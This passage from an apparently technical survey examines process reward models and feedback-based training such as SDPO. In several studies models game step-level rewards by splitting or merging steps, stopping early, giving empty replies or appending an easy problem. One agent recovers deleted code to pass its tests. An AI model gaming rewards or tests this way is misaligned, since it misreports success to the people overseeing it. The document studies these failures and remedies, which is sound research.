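That looks small beside the 0.6 for a favourable verdict, but GRPO divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four solutions to a hard problem, all with the same three correct steps and the same mistake, but one splits its steps into smaller ones. The judge rejects all four. The split solution gets a reward of 0.36 and the others get 0.30. The average is 0.315 and the standard deviation is 0.026, so the split solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. The only correct solution among four would get the same +1.73 if the reward were 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On problems that the model can't yet solve, splitting steps can therefore be reinforced as strongly as solving the problem would be.

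Rahman and colleagues saw the number of steps rise steadily along with the reward. Early in training, the model solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps. Later it took 39 steps to reach the same right answer, writing statements such as "Consider the number $17_b$ in base $b$" as separate steps.

Selective advantage, their most accurate method, has no step count in its formula, but without a penalty for extra steps it led to even more splitting. As solutions grew longer, the judge caught fewer of the wrong steps, and selective advantage has little effect when the judge marks almost everything correct. The exploit therefore depends on the judge missing errors in long solutions, so a better way of averaging the scores would not remove it.

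A cap on the number of rewarded steps limits the incentive directly. Jiang, Qiu and Huang (2026), in *Break the Block*, use one for diffusion language models, which write a block of tokens in parallel instead of one token at a time. Their model learns to end each block with a marker, and part of its reward is

$$R_{\text{ind}} = \min\left(1, \frac{\log(K+1)}{\log(11)}\right)$$

for $K$ blocks. Four blocks earn 0.67, ten earn 1, and any further blocks add nothing. Jiang and colleagues illustrate what happens without this control with an output that has markers scattered inside a single calculation, some of them around single numbers. They don't report how often this occurred. The cap also leaves an incentive to use ten blocks for a problem that needs three.

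### Summed and minimum returns

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the main cause of such exploits is the habit of adding up step rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the return for step $t$ is the sum of its own reward and all later ones. PURE, the method in the paper, instead uses the worst step, as some developers do when choosing between finished solutions. If $r_i$ is the PRM's score for step $i$ and $w$ is the worst step of $n$, the two returns are

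$$G^{\text{sum}}_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i, \qquad G^{\min}_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps before the worst one share its score because they led to it, and steps after it get nothing because they can no longer change the minimum. In practice, PURE multiplies each reward by a weight and then adds them up as usual:

$$r^*_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

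As $T$ approaches zero, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and all other weights approach 0. The sum of the weighted rewards from step $t$ onwards then approaches $r_w$ if $t$ is at or before the worst step and zero if it is after, which matches $G^{\min}_t$. The experiments used $T = 0.1$.

The table applies both returns to an example from the paper, a failed attempt to rotate a complex number. The first three steps only prepare for the solution.

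| Step | Content | PRM score | Summed return | Minimum return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | preparation | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | preparation | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | preparation | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
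| 9 | solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

Before any baseline is subtracted, the summed return makes the preparation more likely and the solution less likely, including its correct steps. A model trained this way can learn to prepare without ever solving anything, as Cheng and colleagues observed. The minimum return makes the first seven steps less likely, much as a penalty for a wrong final answer would. It also stays within the range of a single score regardless of the number of steps, whereas a sum over 50 steps can range from −50 to 50 if scores lie between −1 and 1.

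Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed returns collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average over five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. With minimum returns, the best checkpoint reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on final answers. Training with minimum returns also matched the MATH-500 accuracy of training on final answers with about 30% as many updates.

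Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%, but nearly all of that gain came from AMC23, a small set of competition problems. On the other four benchmarks, the combined method averaged 46.0%, the PRM alone 45.4% and answer-based training 45.3%. Minimum returns therefore mainly made training faster and more stable, and improved final accuracy only a little.

### Merging a solution into one step

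Some reward formulas give long solutions lower scores, and models exploit them by writing fewer steps. Rahman and colleagues' global step-reward gives each correct step $1/K$ in a solution of $K$ steps, so a fully correct solution earns 1 in total regardless of how many steps it has. But the method then subtracts the average step reward $\mu_s$ from every step's reward, so solutions with more steps have more subtracted in total.

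Two fully correct solutions with the same content can score differently if one is written as a single step and the other as four. The single step gets a reward of 1 and each of the four gets 0.25, so the five rewards have an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The single step scores (1 − 0.4)/0.3 = +2. Each of the four steps scores (0.25 − 0.4)/0.3 = −0.5, and because later scores count towards earlier steps, the first of them gets a total of −2. These figures have a weight of 0.2 in the full formula, but if the judge accepts every solution in the group, the other term is zero and training favours the single step.

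Rahman and colleagues' model learned to put its whole solution inside one pair of step tags. Cheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they subtracted an average from each step, and fixed it by calculating the baseline over a fixed number of tokens. From the same base model, ScalePRM's training thus produced much longer lists of steps under one formula and a single step under another. This suggests that the formula causes the exploit and that the model has no prior tendency towards long or short steps.

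### Stopping early

The minimum return removes the incentive to add steps, but creates one to leave them out. For any solution cut off after step $m$,

$$\min(r_1,\dots,r_m) \;\ge\; \min(r_1,\dots,r_n) \qquad \text{for } m < n$$

so stopping early never lowers the minimum. In the complex-number example, stopping after the three preparatory steps would raise it from −0.70 to 0.75. A model under minimum returns doesn't learn this from its failed attempts, but it can learn it once it happens to produce a response that stops early.

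Cheng and colleagues found that all their runs with PRM rewards alone ended in a related exploit. After 270 updates in the main run, the PRM's reward rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. The model had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. Their PRM scores each step from left to right without information about whether more steps follow, so it can't penalise an answer for ending too early.

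Gadetsky and colleagues used PURE's minimum returns to train Qwen2.5-7B with different PRMs. With a PRM trained on human step labels, the model was giving empty or nearly empty replies after about 30 updates. With their unsupervised PRM, the model began exploiting the reward after about 100 updates by writing one correct step and stopping. Asked for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n-7|=3$, it explained that $2n-7$ must be 3 or −3 and ended there. Such replies scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

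To find out why the exploits differed, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised one. The model then wrote complete solutions as one long step. They conclude that the type of exploit depends mainly on the pattern of the labels and less on how the PRM learns from them. A complete solution in one step can still be correct, as it was in their example, so this exploit does the least harm to the user. But the PRM gives a one-step solution only one score, so the feedback is no longer local but sequence-level.

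In their experiments, two Qwen2.5-Math models completed training on the unsupervised PRM alone without any sign of hacking, which qualifies Cheng and colleagues' view that a model will always exploit a PRM if it has no other reward. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems did not reliably help. One of the models trained with the human-labelled PRM collapsed earlier with these checks than without them.

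Early stopping is the most worrying of these exploits for span-level feedback on medical answers. If trainers only mark faulty spans, an answer starts at zero and can only lose reward, so an empty answer gets the best possible score. Preventing this requires some reward for completeness, which has to come from judging the whole answer.

### Clipping, differencing and format rules

Gao and colleagues proposed two ways to stop needless steps from adding to the total. Clipping subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and sets anything positive to zero:

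$$r_k = \min(q_k - \eta,\; 0)$$

Clipping subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, scores of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.20 become 0, 0 and −0.70. Steps that score above the threshold add nothing, so padding a solution with them can't raise its total. But an empty solution also gets the highest possible total, zero, so clipping works only alongside a reward for the right answer.

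Differencing, which they call Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} q_k - q_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ q_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

Adding these up from step $k$ onwards cancels everything except $q_k$. Each step except the last therefore gets its own score plus the reward for the final answer, however many steps follow. Vague, unobjectionable steps can still score well, but writing more of them no longer increases the return.

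In the experiment where raw PRM scores had cut accuracy to 11.2%, the model reached 30.3% with clipping, 30.7% with differencing and 31.4% with both, compared with 30.6% when trained on answers alone. The two methods prevented the damage, but the PRM then added less than one percentage point. More familiar remedies, such as penalising each step or normalising rewards by length, did worse in tests on artificial solutions. With either one, a solution padded with enough repetition could still score higher than the correct solution it came from.

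Clipping and differencing don't help if the judge evaluates the wrong text. When Rahman and colleagues used only the judge's final verdict and set no format rules, the model learned to append a problem it could already solve. In one example, it gave the wrong answer to a question about walking speed, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2 and boxed the result. The judge gave this response the full reward of 1. Models trained with either of the two PRMs reached that maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while their accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

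The exploit also worked on the outcome model, which doesn't score individual steps, though only after about 400 training steps. Local feedback therefore isn't the cause of the exploit, which concerns the boundary of the whole response. Rahman and colleagues stopped it by requiring exactly one answer section and one boxed result, with no text after the answer. These rules work for mathematics but would be hard to write for medical advice, where a good answer may need to cover a related question the patient didn't ask.

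### Fading out the process reward

Another approach is to use step scores only at the start of training. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, tested this on Qwen3.5-9B, which they trained as an agent for editing film trailers. One language model judged each turn, meaning one action by the agent, and another helped to score the finished work. The advantage of turn $t$ was

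$$A_t = A^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

where $A^{\text{out}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage from the final score, $r_t$ is the judge's score for the turn, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation for the same turn number across attempts at the task. In one version $\lambda$ stayed at 0.5 for all 50 updates. In another it fell to zero between updates 20 and 30.

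| Training method | Overall score | Attempts cut off by a limit | Tool calls per attempt | Turns with self-correction phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 | 17.7% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 | 19.0% |
| Fixed process reward | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 | 24.8% |
| Faded process reward | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 | 36.0% |

With the fixed weight, the judge's scores kept rising after update 30 while the final scores fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often reached its limit before it delivered any work. The formula doesn't add up scores over turns, so a long attempt earns nothing for its length alone. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent overused behaviours that the judge scored highly, such as inspecting frames and reasoning at length. Each of these turns could look sensible on its own, so a judge that scores single turns would have trouble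 recognising that there were too many.

Fading out the process reward helped most on the longest task, which was adding sound and transitions to a rough cut. It scored 0.293 there, compared with 0.201 for outcome reward alone. On the other three tasks, the two methods were nearly equal, averaging 0.568 and 0.559 respectively. The comparison covers one final model per method and one kind of work, so the best time to fade out the reward may be quite different elsewhere.

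### Local habit or wider tendency

Step-level training can collapse suddenly for reasons other than the model exploiting step boundaries. For example, if answers grow until they hit a length limit, the limit cuts off the last steps and their markers, so the count of completed steps can fall even though the model divides its work as before. Cheng and colleagues traced a collapse in one run to long, repetitive responses that the answer checker had accepted as correct. Training failed within five updates of the first such responses. They had doubled the weight of the process rewards in this run, but the reward that caused the collapse came from the answer checker. Logging response length, cut-offs and repetition alongside the number of steps can help distinguish these causes.

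Where the exploits are genuine, they easily pass the first of the five tests for a disposition, which is that the behaviour recurs on new prompts. Rahman and colleagues' model failed on test problems from MATH-500 and AIME, and Zhao and colleagues' agent ran out of turns on films that were not in its training data. A model that learns to exploit a reward therefore learns more than a fix for individual prompts. But the new prompts resembled the training problems and asked for the same format, so a habit tied to that format would also have passed the test.

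Some models also moved from one exploit to another. When Cheng and colleagues gave repetitive answers no reward, the model began repeating itself in ways their detector missed. In work by Gadetsky and colleagues, one model switched from empty replies to continuing the user's instructions, with sentences such as "If you need to use variables or special functions, define them clearly". This resembles the second test, in which a behaviour spreads to a variant that nobody marked. However, training was still rewarding the new variants when they appeared. The switch shows that optimisation can find another weakness in the same reward, which could happen even in a model with no general tendency to exploit rewards.

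The video-editing agent provides the only evidence on whether habits persist after the process reward is gone. Once that reward had faded to zero, the agent trained on outcomes alone for 20 more updates. At the end, it still inspected more frames and used more self-correction phrases than an agent that had never had a process reward, while the harmful habit, failing to finish, had mostly disappeared. This is hopeful for local feedback, but Zhao and colleagues counted phrases without checking whether the corrections were valid, and the outcome reward may have helped maintain the habits.

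None of these studies took a model that had learned an exploit and tested it on a different kind of task. They measured rewards, accuracy, response length, the number of steps or turns, and sometimes the distance from the starting model, all on tasks similar to those used in training. In other research, models that learned to hack rewards went on to misbehave more broadly, but nobody has shown this for splitting or merging steps. A direct test would take a model that had learned to split its steps, ask it for medical advice with no step format, and then give it a programming task whose reward has a different weakness. If the model wrote the advice normally and didn't look for the new weakness, step-splitting would count as a local habit, even if it appeared in every mathematics solution the model wrote.

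## Written comments turned into token-level training signals

A step score can make a bad sentence less likely, but it doesn't identify what was wrong with the sentence. If a trainer instead comments on the ibuprofen answer with "Nobody can promise that", the objection applies to every promise of safety, including those the trainer has never seen. Self-distillation turns such comments into a separate training signal for each token. It has improved behaviour on new prompts in some experiments. In mathematics, however, much of the benefit remained when the extra text was unrelated to the problem, so training on a comment that gives a reason doesn't guarantee that the model learns the reason.

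### Scoring the same answer twice

Models can often use a comment to improve an answer while the comment is in the prompt. It is harder to train them to give equally improved first answers, before anyone has commented. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning on an answer, a critique and a revision improved the revisions but hardly the first answers. Training the model to produce the revised answer directly from the original question worked better.

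Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the revision. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), has four steps:

1. The model writes a response $y$ to a prompt $x$.
2. It receives feedback $f$, such as an error message, a failed test or a written comment.
3. The same model, now with $f$ in its prompt, computes a probability for every token of the response it has already written. In this role it is called the self-teacher.
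4. Training moves the probabilities that the model assigns without $f$ towards those of the self-teacher.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_{t} \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \text{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})]\big)$$

As in TDPO, sg blocks the gradient, which here stops the self-teacher from drifting towards the ordinary model and learning to ignore the comment. The gradient of this loss has the same form as in reinforcement learning, with the advantage

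$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

for every vocabulary item $v$ at position $t$. The ratio of the two probabilities thus acts as a reward for each token. The table gives invented figures for the word after "three days of ibuprofen will" when the comment is "Nobody can promise that".

| Next word | Probability without the comment | Probability with the comment | Advantage |
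|---|---|---|---|
| "definitely" | 20% | 2% | −2.30 |
| "probably" | 30% | 50% | +0.51 |
| all others together | 50% | 48% | −0.04 |

GRPO would give "definitely" the same advantage as every other word in the answer. SDPO penalises it separately and also rewards "probably", which the model never wrote.

In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Its function included n, and the feedback was "Don't include n". The self-teacher's probabilities fell mainly where the code set the end of the range, although nobody had marked it. Unlike a marked span, a comment can in principle also address an omission. If the comment is "You left out stomach bleeding", the self-teacher can assign more probability to a sentence about bleeding at the point where the answer ended.

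SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret the comment but doesn't train that ability directly. In *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) argue that this is why progress stalls, so they also train the self-teacher to tell successful answers from failed ones. Their method beat SDPO on science and programming, but reinforcement learning on outcomes alone still did best on hard mathematics and on base models.

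### SDPO's results

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. However, the model was trained and scored on the same problems, with half of each problem's tests used for feedback and all of them for the final score. The result therefore shows that the model learned to solve problems it had practised on, but gives little evidence of how well it would solve new ones.

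SDPO averaged 70.2% on separate test questions for the science and tool-use tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO did better on biology with both models tested. When an answer failed in these tasks, the self-teacher's prompt contained one of the model's own successful answers to the same question rather than a written comment.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version of SDPO that averaged the advantages over each response, so that every token in it got the same value, as in GRPO. On the programming problems, this version still clearly beat GRPO, and assigning separate values to tokens improved accuracy further. So the benefit came partly from the extra information in the feedback and partly from applying it token by token.

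Larger models gained more from SDPO. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO, presumably because such a small model makes poor use of feedback. But the self-teacher can help even with problems it can't solve. In a separate experiment, the model trained on one very hard problem at a time, using the error messages from its own failed attempts. At the start, the self-teacher produced no correct answers for most of these problems. Within 2,750 attempts, the model found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling without training.

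### Effects on other tasks

After the programming runs, Hübotter and colleagues tested the models on instruction-following, general knowledge, difficult user requests and creative writing. The average score fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO, to 41.8 with GRPO, and to 41.4 with fine-tuning on answers that the self-teacher had written. SDPO lowered the average slightly less than the alternatives, but the feedback on code brought no general improvement, and the creative writing score fell from 13.7 to 11.1.

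Comments from ordinary users had a broader effect. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) applied SDPO to 14,000 real conversations, treating each user's next message as feedback. In one illustration, a user asks for YES or NO only, receives "YES, water is wet", and complains. The self-teacher then lowers the probability of the extra words. After training, Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks, rising from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9% to 85.0% on IFEval, which tests precise instructions. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on difficult requests, and two Olmo models changed little.

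This is better evidence for a disposition than the programming results, because the complaints concerned particular answers and the benchmarks used unrelated prompts. Following instructions more closely is also a recognisable tendency. But the figures only compare each model before and after training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the content of the complaints.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found an unwanted general effect. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with SDPO and gave the self-teacher a full correct solution, accuracy fell by about 40% on the 2024 AIME problems and by about 15% on AMC23. Training with GRPO slightly improved accuracy on both.

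Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to suppressed uncertainty. With a full solution in its prompt, the model used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "maybe" about 9 times per response, compared with 183 times without one. The responses were also much shorter, but even per token these words were only a third as common. Having the answer removed the need to express doubt, and the student learned to write as confidently without having the answer. A trainer who shows the self-teacher a reference answer along with the comment "Nobody can promise that" could therefore make the model sound more certain while trying to make it sound less so.

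Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The model's AIME score fell from 54.8% to 20.2% after training on 800 correct responses written with the solution in view, but only to 51.0% after training on 800 correct responses written without it. The first set was also far shorter, so the experiment can't show whether the score fell because the model expressed less doubt or because it reasoned less. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution. When they relaxed the loss on words that signal reconsideration, a smaller model used those words about as often as before.

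*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, suggests that the more the extra information presupposes the solution, the more likely the model is to memorise it instead of learning from it, which fits these results. The review classes error feedback as partial information, so a short comment should be safer than a worked solution.

### A hint for one faulty turn

SDPO keeps the feedback in context for the entire response. In May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* described a narrower version, which the company used to train a programming agent. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one task. If it calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets the error "Tool not found" and carries on successfully, the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

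Cursor's method inserts a short hint just before the faulty turn. If the model called an unavailable tool, for example, the hint can be a reminder that lists the available ones. The hint makes the model assign less probability to the unavailable tool and more to a valid one. A KL loss then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that turn only. Reinforcement learning on the whole trajectory continues at the same time. Cursor used the hints for several kinds of behaviour, including coding style and communication with users.

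The loss covers a single turn, so it doesn't penalise earlier turns that led to the mistake, though it can still affect them through the shared weights. What the model learns from the reminder probably depends on how much the training tasks vary. If the available tools differ from task to task and the ordinary prompt lists them, the model can match the hinted probabilities reliably only by using that list. If the same tool is always missing, the model can just learn to avoid that tool's name.

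The post reports no experiment that isolates the method's effect. Composer 2.5 also trained on harder problems and on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so its better benchmark results can't be credited to the hints. Keeping the whole-trajectory reward is a sensible precaution, since it still penalises a local change that makes the task fail. But that reward has its own weaknesses, as Cursor found when the model recovered deleted code from leftover files to pass its tests.

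### From a critique to marked spans

Text2Grad uses the comment to decide which words to reward or penalise. In *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o reasons about a response, writes a critique, and lists good and poor spans that the critique supports. A smaller reward model learns to produce both the critique and the lists. Each token in a good span then gets a reward of +1, each token in a poor span gets −1, and all others get 0. (Human annotators can also mark spans directly.)

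The main model trains on these rewards with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of unfinished answers. As in step-scored GRPO, later rewards count towards earlier tokens, but here they are discounted. At a typical discount factor of 0.95 per token, a reward 20 tokens later counts for 36% of its value.

Wang and colleagues compared this with PPO trained on whole-response scores. They also tried a version in which GPT-4o marked the spans without first reasoning in writing.

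| Training signal | Summaries (overlap with human ones, ROUGE-L) | Programming (average accuracy) | AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response score | 0.262 | 62.5% | 32.4% |
| Spans with written reasoning | 0.291 | 66.1% | 34.7% |
| Spans without written reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2% | 28.6% |

Local feedback can do harm if it marks the wrong places. On two of the three tasks, spans marked without written reasoning gave worse results than no spans. In programming, the model trained on them scored below the untrained model's 61.1%. When the annotation covered about 70% of the tokens in summaries instead of 30%, ROUGE-L fell to 0.196 because many of the marks landed on function words.

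The written reasons here improve the choice of spans, but the update uses only the values +1, 0 and −1. A penalty on "will definitely do you no harm" is the same whether the critique called the phrase false, rude or too long, so the model can learn a general lesson only from what the penalised spans have in common. Self-distillation retains more of the comment, because different objections can make different replacements more likely.

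Text2Grad also has trouble with omissions. In one of the paper's examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the spans labelled as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor". Training would make these phrases less likely without directly encouraging the model to mention the fear.

### Generic and input-specific credit

A self-teacher can favour a token because it suits the particular question, or because it would seem suitable after almost any question. In May 2026, Shen, Huang and colleagues, in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, showed that SDPO's reward mixes the two. They first give the reward a probabilistic meaning. If the model's predictions with and without feedback belong to one consistent joint distribution $P$, then for the token $y_t$ that the model wrote,

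$$A_t(y_t) = \log P(f \mid x, y_{\le t}) - \log P(f \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A token's reward measures how much the token raises the probability of the feedback, and the sum of these rewards over a response measures how informative the whole response is about the feedback. This interpretation suits feedback such as a correct answer better than a complaint. A false promise makes the complaint "Nobody can promise that" more probable, but the self-teacher should make the promise less probable, because its prompt presents the complaint as guidance.

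In a programming example, the reward was almost as high for the word "import" and the phrase "To solve this problem efficiently" as for words about the actual algorithm. To separate the two, Shen and colleagues keep the response and the feedback but replace the question with another one from the same batch. If the self-teacher still considers a token likely, that part of its preference is generic. Their method, CREDIT, subtracts a fraction of it:

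$$R_t(v) = A_t(v) - \frac{\lambda}{C}\sum_{k=1}^{C} \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x'_k, y_{<t}, f)$$

Here $x'_1, \dots, x'_C$ are the replacement questions, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a slowly updated copy of the model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. One replacement question was enough, and it added only about 1% to the training time. In the programming example, the correction removed most of the reward for generic words, increased it for relevant words such as "swap", and penalised "median", which belonged to a wrong algorithm.

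CREDIT was modestly more accurate than SDPO. On science and tool use, Qwen3-8B averaged 67.0% with CREDIT and 66.0% with SDPO, while Olmo-3-7B averaged 68.2% with CREDIT and 63.8% with SDPO. Just over half of Olmo's gain came from biology, where each score had a margin of error of more than 11 points. On LiveCodeBench, CREDIT scored 49.8% and SDPO 48.1%. The best values of $\lambda$ were only 0.05 to 0.1, and stronger corrections made the model worse.

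Generic credit is mostly a distraction when a task has one right answer, but it may be what the trainer wants when teaching a disposition, since "Nobody can promise that" is a good objection to overclaims on any subject. Suppose the self-teacher assigns the probabilities in the ibuprofen table even when the question is about a software patch. With $\lambda = 0.1$, CREDIT changes the reward for "definitely" from −2.30 to −1.91 and the reward for "probably" from +0.51 to +0.58. The gap between them shrinks by about 11%, which slightly weakens a lesson that should apply to every subject. This follows from the formula, but Shen and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers.

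Other experiments suggest that the generic part can produce much of the improvement. In *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026) gave the self-teacher a worked solution to a different mathematics problem and told it that the solution was not a hint. On the 2024 AIME problems, Qwen3-8B improved from 28.5% to 55.8%, compared with 45.0% when the self-teacher had the solution to the problem being solved. But physics examples greatly reduced accuracy, and when the self-teacher for Qwen3-4B had only the problem itself, accuracy fell from 23.2% to 1.2%. A worked mathematical solution seems to have made the self-teacher better at judging mathematical writing in general.

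Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points when the self-teacher had no solution, by 1.7 when it had the answer to another problem, and by 3.1 when it had a polished solution to the right problem. The self-teacher scored the student's answers with the model's reasoning mode on, while the student wrote them with it off, which probably explains much of the gain without a solution. If generic credit is this useful, it makes sense that CREDIT works best when it removes only a little of that credit.

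These two studies used solutions rather than critiques, so the effect of comments might depend more on their content. The same control would be easy to run on comments by giving the self-teacher a comment on a different answer. If the model improves just as much, it hasn't learned from the comment's content.

### When the reason survives training

A comment's phrasing also affects which tokens get credit. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026), a larger model checked mathematical solutions step by step, copying correct steps word for word and rewriting wrong ones. With these critiques, the self-teacher penalised mainly the tokens around the error. When it had a separate reference solution instead, it penalised nearly every token, even in correct answers, because the reference used different wording. The step-by-step critiques led to 35.8% accuracy,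 compared with 30.6% for reference solutions and 19.7% for GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and each figure comes from the best checkpoint on that test, so the gaps may be inflated.

The critique had to copy out the correct steps. When it only labeled a step as correct, the self-teacher still lowered the probability of that step's tokens. Kara and Ersoy suspect that copied steps get high probabilities because of a copying mechanism, which repeats text already in the prompt. If so, a high probability largely reflects the presence of the step's words in the prompt, and doesn't necessarily show that the self-teacher used the critic's judgment.

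After training, the model no longer has any comment in its prompt. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites one explanation for failures in mathematics, which is that the student can learn only an average of its teachers. For SDPO's loss with a fixed self-teacher, the best average at a given point in an answer is

$$\pi^*(v) \;\propto\; \prod_f \pi(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})^{w_f}$$

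where $w_f$ is the share of cases in which the model gets comment $f$. Suppose half the comments on an ibuprofen answer object to the promise and the other half are about something else and leave the probabilities unchanged. The probability of "definitely" then falls from 20% to 6.7%, whereas it would fall to 2% if every comment objected.

Averaging therefore preserves an objection that recurs across many answers better than a correction that applies to only one. But it preserves recurring wording just as well. If every comment concerns the word "definitely", the model can match its self-teacher by avoiding that word, even if the comments clearly explain why. Stating the reason more abstractly may not solve this. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared full solutions with a named strategy, a general framing and a problem category, and the best choice varied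 with model size and task. A more promising approach is to make the same objection to many different phrases on many subjects, so that avoiding any one phrase is not enough.

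## Marked errors and whether their correction transfers to new topics

Training on marked errors can reduce errors on topics where no errors were marked. In the best-measured case, Mask-DPO, training on sentences labelled true or false raised a model's factuality on unseen topics from 49.2% to 77.5%. But ordinary DPO on the same answers reached 68.4%, so whole-response preferences account for much of the gain. On biographies, the model made fewer errors partly because it stated fewer facts.

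### What the position of a mark adds

An early experiment isolated the effect of position unusually well. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained GPT-2 to continue web text without becoming offensive. A classifier $P$ scored toxicity from 0 to 1. One version of the model received $1 - P(y)$ at the end of the response $y$. The other received a reward after each sentence $j$, equal to the drop in toxicity that the sentence caused:

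$$r_j = P(y_{1:j-1}) - P(y_{1:j}), \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j = P(\varnothing) - P(y)$$

The sentence rewards add up to the whole-response reward apart from a constant. The total reward therefore ranked responses the same way in both versions, which differed only in where the reward arrived. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one reward at the end and to 0.081 with a reward after each sentence. Sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent. However, the responses were at most 48 tokens long, and the test prompts were of the same kind as the training prompts.

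Wu and colleagues then trained a model to answer questions from reference passages, using marks made by people. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases and false sentences, and judged whether the answer as a whole was missing information. A separate reward model learned each kind of judgment. Human evaluators found fewer errors of each kind than in a model trained on ordinary preferences. In 200 comparisons of overall quality, they preferred the model trained on marks 30.5% of the time and the other model 24.5%, a difference of 12 comparisons that could easily be chance.

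The model improved mainly on the kinds of errors that were marked. When Wu and colleagues removed the factuality reward and kept the other two, the share of sentences that passed the factuality check fell from 73.5% before reinforcement learning to 64.0%. Without the relevance reward, answers became about three-quarters longer because the model copied from the passages. If training had taught the model a general disposition to answer carefully, it should have protected these qualities at least a little even when they weren't rewarded.

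### Rewriting one disliked span at a time

Marks can also guide rewriting. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (December 2025), CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues collected marks on 277 answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators highlighted 1,303 spans they disliked and ticked reasons such as "It's too wordy". The same model then rewrote the disliked spans from left to right, one per step.

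If an annotator had marked a vague opening and the false promise in the ibuprofen answer, the first rewrite would fix the opening and the second would fix the promise. Each version and the next form a preference pair. CH-Wang and colleagues compared these stepwise pairs with several alternatives and calculated Elo scores for the trained models from human comparisons on 40 new prompts and a model judge's comparisons on 138.

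| Training | Preference pairs | Elo from people | Elo from a model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitating the full rewrites | 0 | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary A/B preferences | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and full rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

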